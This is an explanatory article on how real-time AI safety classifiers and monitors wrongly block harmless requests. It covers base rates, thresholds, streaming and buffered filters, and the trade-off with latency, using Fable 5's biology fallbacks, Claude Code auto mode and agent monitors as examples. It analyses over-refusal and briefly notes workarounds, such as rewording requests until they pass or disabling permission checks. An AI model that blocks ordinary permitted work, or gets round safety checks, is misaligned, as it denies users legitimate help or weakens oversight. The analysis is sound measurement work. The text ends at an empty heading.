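# The cost of overcautious refusals by real-time AI safety checks

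## What a real-time safety check is and how it can be too cautious

A real-time safety check is an automatic test that must give its verdict before or while an AI system's answer or action takes effect. Companies use these checks to stop rare but serious harm, but they also stop some harmless things. For example, on 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had offered to the general public. The next day a technology writer asked it "What is protein?" and the system handed the question to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, as the writer recounted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. By the time the article came out, the same question got a normal answer.

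The safety check also blocked other schoolbook questions. One user asked about mitochondria and got a pop-up notice instead of an answer, according to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). Anthropic warned in the notice that its safety measures "may flag safe, normal content as well."

Anthropic had expected this. Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, a model good enough at hacking and biology research to give an attacker real help. At launch, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even with overly broad safeguards, and that for now most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. Two months later, Anthropic defended the decision in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), arguing that waiting for a more precise check would have delayed the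 model by weeks or months for everyone, and that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

The check that flagged the protein question is a classifier, a model that sorts an input, output or action into classes, here "allow" and "block". It is separate from Fable 5 and runs on every request. When it flags one, the system re-runs the request on an Opus model, tells the user about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it is called a fallback. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger a block, and that a block can come in the middle of an answer, after the user has begun to read it.

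What happens after a check flags a request depends on the product. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus automatically, while developers using Fable 5 through its programming interface got a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves. Both outcomes count as blocks because the check kept the request from the model the user had chosen.

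### Trained refusals and later review

People often say "the model refused" when a safety check intervened, but developers also train chatbots to decline certain requests themselves. A trained refusal is part of the model's own answer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes this training as an attempt to teach judgement. Claude learns to turn down requests for malicious code, for instance, but also to discuss self-harm with care when a flat refusal would be wrong. A model that declines in this way has access to the conversation and can explain itself, ask what the user wants or give part of an answer. Fable 5 couldn't do any of this with a flagged question because the question never reached it.

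The difference also affects how developers measure caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, reports tests of whether the model refuses legitimate requests. OpenAI ran these tests on the model without its surrounding safeguards. That is a sensible way to study the model, but a good result doesn't show how often users will be blocked once the classifiers are running.

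A company can also look for misuse after the fact, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls offline monitoring. Because nobody is waiting for the result, offline monitoring can use more computation and time on each conversation, and Anthropic found that it performs better than the real-time classifiers. But it detects a dangerous answer only after the user has received it. The company can then respond by, for example, closing the account or retraining a classifier on an attack that got through. Offline monitoring also lets the company estimate how many harmless requests the real-time check has been blocking, which the real-time check can't measure on its own.

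Companies run all of these together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as layers of one defence against cyber misuse. A check is real-time if it can intervene while the model is still working, whatever technique it uses. Astra, for example, runs under a monitor that examines the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. The monitor is a real-time check rather than a form of later review because it can pause or stop the task, instead of only writing to a log for staff to read the next morning. This also means it can interrupt legitimate work.

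### The four possible outcomes

A request is either harmless or harmful, and the check either allows it or blocks it, which gives four outcomes. "Positive" means that the check blocked the request, and "true" or "false" means that the decision was correct or incorrect.

| | The check allows it | The check blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request or action** | True negative: the user carries on | False positive: a wrong block |
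| **Harmful request or action** | False negative: the harm gets through | True positive: the check prevents harm |

In the top row of the table, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the check blocks (false positives divided by all harmless cases). In the bottom row, recall is the share of harmful cases that it blocks (true positives divided by all harmful cases). The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that get through, so it equals one minus recall. Recall and the false positive rate are both 100% for a check that blocks everything and 0% for one that blocks nothing.

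Most classifiers produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the check blocks a request. Suppose a biology classifier gives six requests these scores, invented for illustration.

| Request | Harmful? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe for bread | No | 0.02 |
| "What is protein?" | No | 0.30 |
| A nurse asks what dose of a drug is toxic | No | 0.55 |
| A disguised request for help with a dangerous pathogen | Yes | 0.60 |
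| A vaccine researcher asks how to grow a virus | No | 0.80 |
| An open request for help with a biological weapon | Yes | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the check blocks only the last request. Its false positive rate is zero out of four, but its recall is one out of two because it misses the disguised request. A threshold of 0.58 catches both harmful requests but also blocks the vaccine researcher's, so recall rises to two out of two and the false positive rate to one out of four. A threshold of 0.25 also blocks the nurse's request and the protein question, which raises the false positive rate to three out of four. On this list, lowering the threshold from 0.58 to 0.25 catches no more harmful requests, since both were already blocked.

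A developer might choose a threshold of 0.25 because the next disguised request may score 0.40, and nobody knows in advance how well an attacker will hide. The safety margin is the band of probably harmless cases that a check is deliberately set to block so that it is more likely to catch harmful ones. Anthropic describes such a margin in its account of the biology safeguards and says that at launch it had set the margin so wide that the classifier blocked requests that were almost certainly benign. By that account, the company had accepted in advance that some harmless questions would be blocked, although it did not choose "What is protein?" in particular.

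The example also shows that changing the threshold can't fix every error. No threshold blocks the disguised request, which scores 0.60, and allows the vaccine researcher's, which scores 0.80. To get both right, the developer has to improve the classifier so that it scores the disguised request higher than the researcher's, which may be hard because the two might use nearly the same words. As Anthropic points out, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A company that wants fewer wrong blocks can raise the threshold, which lowers recall if any harmful requests score between the old and new thresholds, or build a better classifier, which takes time. Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5 relied on a retrained classifier with more detailed rules about what to allow.

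Anthropic uses "false positive" in two senses. It trains its classifiers on written rules about which content to block, and it defines a false positive as a case where the classifier fires on content outside those rules. If the rules cover nearly all of biology, blocking the protein question is arguably not an error, because the classifier did what the rules required. Elsewhere in the same post, though, the company also applies the term to very low-risk requests that fall inside the safety margin. The person asking gets no answer either way, so the broader definition, any harmless request or action that the check blocks, is better for measuring what people lose to caution. A company that counts only departures from its own rules can report a low false positive rate simply because its rules are broad.

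Overrefusal is the wider term for refusing or blocking anything that should have been allowed, whether the model or a separate check does it.

### The same structure in other systems

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer, so its safety check has to judge actions. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user to approve commands and file changes one by one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing these prompts with a classifier that checks the riskier actions before they run. Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of the code, and the agent starts deleting branches on the shared server. The classifier blocks the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to undo and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If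 the user did mean the shared branches, the block is a false positive. The command is the same in both cases, so whether it is harmful depends on what the user intended, which the classifier has to infer from a few words. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of the company's paid plans would start with this check in place of the approval prompts.

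Live chat uses the same kind of check. On the streaming site Twitch, viewers post messages in real time, and a tool called AutoMod holds suspicious ones until a human moderator allows or denies them. A held message is at first only delayed, but in a fast-moving chat it may no longer be relevant by the time it appears. Broadcasters set the threshold for their own channels by choosing one of five levels, from no filtering to the strongest, and can set different levels for different categories, such as swearing and misogyny.

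*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of AutoMod, found that the tool was both too cautious and too permissive. It blocked harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people, and it let through many hateful messages that contained no slur. AutoMod removed those hateful messages once the auditors added slurs to them. A broadcaster who moves the filter up or down a level gets fewer errors of one kind and more of the other, but the tool still relies on particular words.

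An industrial robot's protective stop follows the same pattern, but with no language to interpret. Sensors watch the space around a moving arm, and the controller halts the arm when a reading suggests that a person is too close. A true positive is a stop that keeps the arm from hitting someone, and a false positive is a stop set off by a stray reflection. A false negative occurs when the arm keeps moving towards a person the sensors missed, who may be injured within a fraction of a second. The robot has no equivalent of Opus 4.8 to take over the job, so the arm stands still until it can safely restart.

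### What happens after a wrong block

Companies that run these checks expect to interrupt legitimate users. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long-running tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic has narrowed Fable 5's biology check since June. But flagged biology and cybersecurity requests still go to less capable models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for the version current in late 2026.

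When a check interrupts people, they may look for a workaround, which is anything a user does to avoid the check. Some reword the request, and Anthropic advises that editing a message before retrying often helps. Users of Claude Code can turn off all its permission prompts with a single setting. Others may switch to a different product. Most workarounds are innocent, but attackers also reword requests until they pass. If strict settings lead many people to switch a check off, its recall can look excellent in tests while a growing share of risky actions goes unchecked.

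Complaints about wrong blocks also push the company to loosen the threshold. A looser threshold gives users fewer reasons to avoid the check, which may keep more activity under its protection, but it may also let more harm through. Which effect is larger depends on how good the classifier is, how easily users can leave and how bad a single miss would be. The central question is how wrong blocks, workarounds and the pressure to loosen thresholds affect one another, and how much protection is left as a result.

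## Why small error rates produce many wrong blocks

Even if a safety check wrongly blocks only a tiny share of harmless requests, most of its blocks can be mistakes. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so that tiny share can exceed the total number of harmful requests.

### How often a block is correct

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its safety check blocks 95 of those 100. Suppose also that the check wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, the refusal rate that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for a recent Anthropic system on real traffic. It then blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so only 95 of its roughly 595 blocks, or 16%, are correct. If the rate is instead 0.38%, the increase in refusals that *Constitutional Classifiers*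 (2025) reported for an earlier version, the check makes about 3,800 wrong blocks and only 2.4% of its blocks are correct.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence, in this case the probability that a request is harmful after the check has blocked it. Let b be the base rate (the share of all requests that are harmful), r the recall and f the false positive rate. A request is harmful and blocked with probability b × r, and harmless and blocked with probability (1 − b) × f. So:

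share of blocks that are correct = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Pollanen (2026) expresses the same relationship in terms of odds in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*. The odds that a blocked request is harmful equal the odds before the check ran, multiplied by r / f. This ratio is how many times more likely the check is to block a harmful request than a harmless one. In the example with the lower false positive rate, the ratio is 1,900, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so after a block they are still only about 1 to 5. For half the blocks to be correct, the ratio would have to be 9,999, which at 95% recall means a false positive rate of about 0.0095%. The paper is about software that predicts which US defendants will be arrested for a violent crime before trial. If 3% of defendants are, a tool needs a ratio of about 32 for half its warnings to be correct. Pollanen estimates that current tools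 have ratios between 2 and 6.

Better recall would barely help the chatbot. If the check caught all 100 harmful requests but still made 500 wrong blocks, 17% of its blocks would be correct instead of 16%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made this point about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging evidence for something without considering how rare that thing is. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the software detects both, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 adds one false alarm a day, so two-thirds of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate was what limited such software, and expected the security officer to start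 ignoring the alarms. An automatic block, however, takes effect whether or not anyone believes it, so a false alarm harms the user.

A check can have high accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, even when most of its blocks are wrong. A check that blocked nothing would be 99.99% accurate on the million requests, while the one that stops 95 of the 100 harmful requests is 99.95% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy for this reason. People can also misread a company's false positive rate as the share of blocks that are wrong. A rate of 0.05% means the check wrongly blocks one harmless request in 2,000, which most users will seldom notice, but 84% of the blocks in the example are still mistakes.

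The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of requests to chatbots are malicious, based on earlier studies of real conversations. At that rate, if a detector catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 10% of the others, 44% of its flags are correct. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for coding agents on data in which 8.1% of cases were rogue. The best monitor, a language model used as a judge, caught 95.4% of the rogue cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If harm were as rare as in the million-request example, about 1 in 600 of its alerts would be correct. A test set with many harmful cases can make a check look much more precise than it will be in use.

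### When a wrong block is worth its cost

Whether 500 wrong blocks are too many depends on what the 95 correct ones prevented. Let C_block be the cost of a wrong block and C_miss the cost of a missed harm, and suppose that a request has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, because the block is a mistake only if the request was harmless. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_block, which rearranges to:

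block when p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

This is a rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), simplified by assuming that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose that wrongly refusing a payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. The bank should refuse a $20 payment only if fraud is more likely than not. It should refuse a $1,980 payment once the chance of fraud passes 1%, even though a payment just above that threshold is almost certainly legitimate.

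The threshold falls quickly as a miss becomes more expensive:

| Cost of a miss, in wrong blocks | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 9,999 | 0.01% |
| 999,999 | 0.0001% |

In the million-request example, one request in 10,000 is harmful. If missing a harmful request does more harm than wrongly blocking 9,999 harmless ones, a company that can't tell them apart should block every request. Anthropic followed this logic when it launched Fable 5 and blocked almost all biology queries.

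Of the roughly 999,400 requests the check allows, five are harmful, or about 1 in 200,000. If a miss does as much harm as a million wrong blocks, the same formula would justify blocking all of these requests too, which would mean closing the service. A company that stays open is implicitly treating a miss as less harmful than that, or a wrong block as more harmful. One good reason to set C_miss lower is that it should be the average damage from a missed request, and most misses won't end in the worst case. The attacker may fail anyway, later review may catch them, or the same information may be available elsewhere. Anthropic defends strict biology checks partly on the grounds that this last condition may not hold, since its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else.

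Nobody can measure these quantities well. Catastrophes are too rare to provide much data, and when C_miss is large, overestimating it tenfold makes the threshold about ten times too low. C_block is uncertain too, because a student might lose a minute to a wrong block while a researcher might lose a day's work. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) recommends evaluating classifiers across a range of thresholds, instead of at a single one, when the harm from errors is uncertain or variable.

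The formula also requires a real probability, which a classifier's score often isn't. Developers may train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples so that the training data includes enough harmful ones. Elkan shows how to correct the classifier's output for the true base rate. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, a score of 0.99 from such a classifier corresponds to a probability of only about 1%. A developer who read the score literally would think the check was blocking requests that were almost certainly harmful, when about 99 out of 100 of them were harmless.

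### How errors add up over a long task

An AI agent may need the check's approval hundreds of times to finish one job. If each harmless action has probability f of being wrongly blocked, it gets through with probability 1 − f, and n such actions all get through with probability (1 − f)^n. So:

chance of at least one wrong block = 1 − (1 − f)^n

For a task with 200 checked actions, this gives:

| False positive rate per action | Chance of at least one wrong block | Average number of wrong blocks |
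|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 10% | 0.1 |
| 0.4% | about 55% | 0.8 |
| 8.5% | nearly 100% | 17 |

Anthropic measured the two higher rates, one for Claude Code's full check and one for its fast first stage alone. It says 0.4% "sounds small" but would be a serious problem for long tasks if every wrong block ended the session. The agent can instead try another route, so a wrong block adds only one retry.

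A developer can also start with an acceptable error rate for the whole task and work backwards to a rate per action. For the chance of any wrong block in 200 actions to stay below 5%, the rate per action must be below about 0.026%. *E-valuator* (2025) applies this approach to systems that check an agent's work for mistakes, using a method that is meant to control the chance of a false alarm across the full sequence of actions.

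The formula assumes that errors are independent, so one wrong block doesn't change the chance of another. Real errors cluster, because a classifier that wrongly blocks one question about viruses will probably wrongly block the next. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found such clusters in the trained refusals of 21 language models. On a test about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Another Llama model refused to answer someone who said they were proud to be Jewish. Error rates also vary by topic for classifiers that are separate from the model. Anthropic says its false positive rates differ between categories such as biology and attempts to copy its models.

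When errors cluster, the same average error rate affects fewer people or tasks, but those affected are wrongly blocked repeatedly. Suppose 10,000 people send 100 harmless requests each and the check wrongly blocks 500 of the million, a false positive rate of 0.05%. If the errors are independent, nearly 5% of these people get at least one wrong block, usually just one. If all the errors fall on 100 biologists, only 1% of people ever get one, but each biologist gets five on average, a false positive rate of 5% for that group.

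Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, three wrong blocks in a row would occur in only about one in 80,000 tasks of 200 actions. They could be far more common in practice, because an agent that retries a blocked action in a slightly different way may be blocked again for the same reason.

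Figures from actual use are hard to compare with the formula. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of one team's session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block. With independent errors at a rate of 0.4%, wrong blocks alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 checked actions. But the 10% includes correct blocks, and the article doesn't give the number of checked actions per session, so we can't use the 10% to test the 0.4% rate.

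### Two ways to reduce wrong blocks

Each threshold gives a check one false positive rate and one recall. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for all thresholds produces a trade-off curve, called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, that runs from the point where the check blocks nothing to the point where it blocks everything. A check that blocked at random would lie on the straight line between those points, so a useful check has to lie above that line.

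Changing the threshold moves the check along its curve. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured how steep the trade can be. They trained a language model to classify text as safe or unsafe after writing out its reasoning, then tightened its threshold to allow fewer false positives. These are its average results:

| False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 15.3% (default threshold) | 76.9% |
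| 5% | 46.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% |
| 1% | 13.8% |

With false positives limited to 1%, the classifier that reasoned before answering caught fewer than one in seven harmful cases, while a version that answered without reasoning first caught 40.0%. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, so the classifier was as confident in many of its mistakes as in its correct answers, and no threshold could separate them. The reasoning version did better when the researchers allowed more false positives, so which classifier is better depends on how many wrong blocks the developer will accept.

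The cost formula is one way to choose a point on the curve. *Constitutional Classifiers* instead sets upper limits on false positives for several sets of test questions, then chooses the thresholds with the highest recall within those limits. This avoids putting a number on the harm of a catastrophe, but the limits still imply a judgement about how many wrong blocks are acceptable.

Catching more harm at the same false positive rate, or making fewer wrong blocks at the same recall, takes a better classifier, for instance one with better training data or more context. Pollanen proves that rescaling the scores while keeping cases in the same order leaves the available combinations of recall and false positives unchanged. Turning a score of 0.99 into a probability of 1% therefore helps a developer choose a threshold, but the classifier gets no better at telling a vaccine researcher from an attacker.

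Al Hasan and Biswas's comparison of 21 models suggests that the trade-off between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones differs a great deal between models. The rates of these two errors had almost no correlation across the models. On one test, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both counts, with 0.80% and 0.16%. The unsafe-answer rates are less certain because they varied with the model used to grade the answers. Even so, the large gap in refusals shows that one model can be much more cautious than another without being noticeably safer.

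A company can reduce wrong blocks by improving its classifier or by raising the threshold for blocking. Anthropic's August update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The company says the retrained classifier is better at telling harmless requests from risky ones and still generally catches harmful content. To tell whether the drop came from a better classifier or a higher threshold, an outsider would need to know the recall before and after the update on the same set of harmful requests.

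## How the time limit shapes what a check can see

A better classifier makes fewer wrong blocks at the same recall, but a real-time check often can't use the best one available because someone is waiting for the result. To reduce latency, the delay between a request or event and the system's response, a developer can run the check earlier, when there is less to read, or use a faster classifier. Either choice can lead to more wrong blocks.

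### Where the check runs

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most chat products stream the answer, so each token appears as soon as the model produces it. Suppose a model takes 0.5 seconds to produce its first token and then writes 50 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer takes about 8 more seconds. Suppose also that each run of the safety check takes 0.3 seconds, unless the check runs on every token, in which case it has to be fast enough that its delay is negligible.

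| Where the check runs | What it can read | First words appear after | What can slip out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before generation | The request and earlier conversation | 0.8 s | A harmful answer to a request that looked harmless |
| In parallel with generation | The same | 0.5 s | The same |
| On each token as it streams | The request and the answer so far | About 0.5 s | The start of a harmful passage |
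| On buffered chunks of 200 tokens | The current chunk and some earlier text | 4.8 s | Harm that is apparent only across several chunks |
| On the whole answer before display | The request and the full answer | 8.8 s | Only what the classifier misses |
| After display | The text already on the screen | 0.5 s | Everything the user reads before the verdict |

A check that runs before the model starts writing adds its whole running time to the user's wait. If the check runs in parallel, the model starts writing at once and the system holds back the first words until the verdict arrives. The check then adds only the part of its running time that exceeds the time to the first word. If the first word takes 0.5 seconds, a 2-second check adds 1.5 seconds instead of 2. Running in parallel wastes computation when the check blocks a response, because the system discards whatever the model has already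 written.

Anthropic runs several classifiers at the same time, each to detect a different type of harm, so the user waits only for the slowest one. But a harmless request has to pass all of them. Five classifiers that each wrongly block 0.1% of harmless requests could together block up to 0.5%.

A check on the request alone depends on a guess about what the model will write. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team notes that some public test sets count borderline requests as safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others count them as unsafe "even if the eventual response might have been harmless". A question about how a poison works might lead to a paragraph on first aid, but a check that runs before generation can't take that into account.

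Measurements on harmless traffic fit this explanation. *PGuard* (2026) reports that several versions of a streaming check wrongly flagged 3.69% to 5.05% of text requests on average, but only 2.32% to 2.80% of responses. A later check isn't always more accurate, though. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested checks on AI agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it ran at the perception stage and on 18.39% when it ran later, at the planning stage.

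Delays add up for agents, which may have to wait for a check before every action. Over 200 actions, a 2-second check adds 400 seconds, while a 0.1-second check adds 20. In the same benchmark, safe tasks took about 20 times as long with RoboSafe, the slowest check, and about 15 times as long with RoboGuard. Llama Guard at the planning stage was the only check that made tasks shorter, perhaps because a wrongly blocked task ends early.

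### Checking an answer as it streams

The Qwen team built two versions of its classifier. Qwen3Guard-Gen reads a complete response, while Qwen3Guard-Stream gives a verdict on every token as it arrives. The team compared them using F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. These are the averages for English responses, by size in parameters (the numbers a model learns in training):

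| Parameters | Reads the whole response | Reads token by token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 billion | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.1 |

Going from the smallest model to the largest raises F1 by 1.9 points, whether the check reads the whole response or goes token by token. Checking token by token lowers F1 by 1.9 to 2.8 points. In these tests, seeing the whole response helped at least as much as using a model 13 times larger. F1 doesn't show how much of the loss came from wrong blocks and how much from missed harm.

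A streaming check has to judge the opening of an answer before the rest is written. This is hard when, for example, an answer explains how burglars defeat a lock and then recommends a better one. To label its training data, the Qwen team cut unsafe responses off after each token and had several models finish them. It marked a token as unsafe only if at least 85% of the completions were unsafe and another model, shown only the text up to that point, also judged it unsafe. The second condition was necessary because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Cunningham and colleagues trained their streaming classifiers to treat a passage as harmless until the harmful part arrives. The Qwen team still warns that its streaming version may produce more false alarms and more misses on unfamiliar material and in languages with little training data, because it has to judge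 ambiguous phrases early.

Each token also gives the check another chance to block a harmless response. *NExT-Guard* (2026) evaluated streaming checks by counting a whole response as unsafe if the check triggered even once. If a check wrongly flagged 0.01% of tokens independently, a harmless 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of being blocked. Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces this risk by requiring two flagged tokens in a row. This helps less if errors cluster, which they probably do because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context.

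Streaming checks usually catch harm soon after it begins. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or debatable sentence in 813 responses, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. It did less well on responses that included the model's written reasoning, which is long and loosely organised. In those responses, it detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about 67% of the time.

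A developer could instead run the whole-response classifier repeatedly during the answer, but the computation grows quickly as the answer gets longer. The Qwen team simulated a check that reread everything written so far after every 32 tokens. A 640-token answer has 20 of these chunks, so the classifier would process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 chunks, more than ten times the length of the answer, while the streaming version processes each token once.

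When a check flags an answer, the system can revise or steer it instead of ending it. The Qwen team also tested a system that holds back 40 tokens. After a flag, it deletes the unsafe part and has the model try again, up to five times. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and users waited an average of 70 extra tokens, or about 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's response when a classifier detects possible spam or malware. With either method, a false positive may delay the answer or make it more cautious rather than block it.

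### Buffered and delayed filters

Many companies check text in larger pieces. The security company F5 offers a service that collects the full response and scans it before showing any of it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds each chunk until the scan is complete, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. AWS says the default is more accurate.

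NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests in which the first token arrived after 0.55 seconds on average with streaming and 3.68 seconds without it. The 0.55 seconds doesn't include waiting for a verdict, because the test used a setting that sends text before the check is finished. NVIDIA checked chunks of 200 tokens with 50 tokens of context, so the classifier wouldn't receive a sentence from 300 tokens earlier, such as a note that the story is fiction.

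Microsoft gives customers of Azure OpenAI, its cloud service for OpenAI's models, a similar choice. By default, the service buffers text and releases each chunk once it has passed the content filter. With the Asynchronous Filter, text appears token by token and the filter runs on it afterwards. According to *Content streaming*, the filter then adds no delay, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 170 English words, enough for a short set of instructions. Microsoft warns that users may see harmful content before the signal arrives and strongly recommends that developers use the signals, for example to redact text already on the screen. Its commitment to protect customers against copyright claims might also not cover material flagged late.

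Microsoft recommends the default for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the Asynchronous Filter for uses such as internal tools and creative writing. Zarfati (2023) announced that filter as a coming preview feature, and it is now available to all customers. Some developers choose it because the default is slow. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for programmers, lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter as a user-reported solution when text arrives "slow and in big chunks". The default's delay can therefore reduce protection even if the check never blocks a harmless answer.

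In both of Microsoft's modes, customers still pay for the tokens generated before the filter cuts off an answer. If the filter wrongly blocks a long answer halfway through, the customer loses the answer and still pays for the part already generated.

Voice products can't redact what a user has already heard. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks that run while the user and the model talk. When they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. For an agent, a completed action is like text a user has already seen. OpenAI runs GPT-6 Astra's monitor for unauthorised behaviour asynchronously, so the model doesn't have to wait for the monitor's result at every step. However, an action may finish before the monitor raises an alert.

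### Why faster checks can make more mistakes

Uber runs a check on every request to its customer-facing agents and on every answer. It blocks attacks and, if the agent's owner wants, requests unrelated to the agent's job. To keep the delay unnoticeable, Uber wanted at least 90% of calls to the classifier to finish within 100 milliseconds. This ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because sending each request to an outside company took too long. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, compared five models that Uber could run itself, using three sets of legitimate requests and a set of attacks:

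| Model | Median latency | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 168 ms | 77–84% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 150 ms | 96–99% | 7% |

The fastest model, with 3 billion parameters, blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The model Uber chose has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so it was almost as fast as the smallest one and wrongly blocked far fewer requests. But it let through about twice as many attacks as Qwen3-VL-30B, which was too slow. For Uber, the time limit mainly reduced the share of attacks the check caught.

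The time limit also restricts how much a classifier can write. Uber's classifier writes a single token, "allow" or "block". At 50 tokens a second, a 100-token explanation would take two seconds. Written reasoning can help a classifier work out why someone is asking, but Chegini and colleagues found that it reduced recall when they allowed very few false positives. A classifier may also get some of the benefit by reasoning in its internal calculations instead of in text. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested a classifier that does this, and it wrongly flagged fewer harmless prompts than a model that wrote its reasoning out.

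A fast check may also have to work without context. Uber limits the length of text its classifier reads and rejects longer prompts, 2.1% of traffic, before the classifier runs. If the agent turns those requests away, the length limit blocks more requests than the classifier's false positives do, since Pal and colleagues report a false positive rate below 1% in production. In the tests on physical agents, giving one check a camera image as well as text cut its false positive rate from 26.76% to 18.12%. But the extra information diluted the signs of danger, which let more attacks through.

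With little context, a classifier has to rely more on individual words, which harmless and harmful requests often share. The Qwen team trained its classifier on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that it wouldn't learn to treat "make" as a warning sign. On two test sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the versions of *PGuard* wrongly flagged between about 6% and 15% of requests, compared with at most about 5% in ordinary text traffic.

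A check's error rate depends on more than its speed and size. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that takes about 22 milliseconds. Training and calibration cut its wrong blocks from 85 to 1 in a set of 238 harmless cases, with almost no change in speed. With so few cases, the true rate could still be around 2%, but that would be far below the 36% measured before. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that translating requests tended to make larger classifiers block more harmless actions and smaller ones miss more harmful actions. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 classifiers on prompts, written reasoning and final answers. Some, including Google's ShieldGemma models, had much higher false positive rates than false negative rates on all three, so they were overcautious even when they had a finished answer to read.

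### OpenAI's additional check for GPT-5.6

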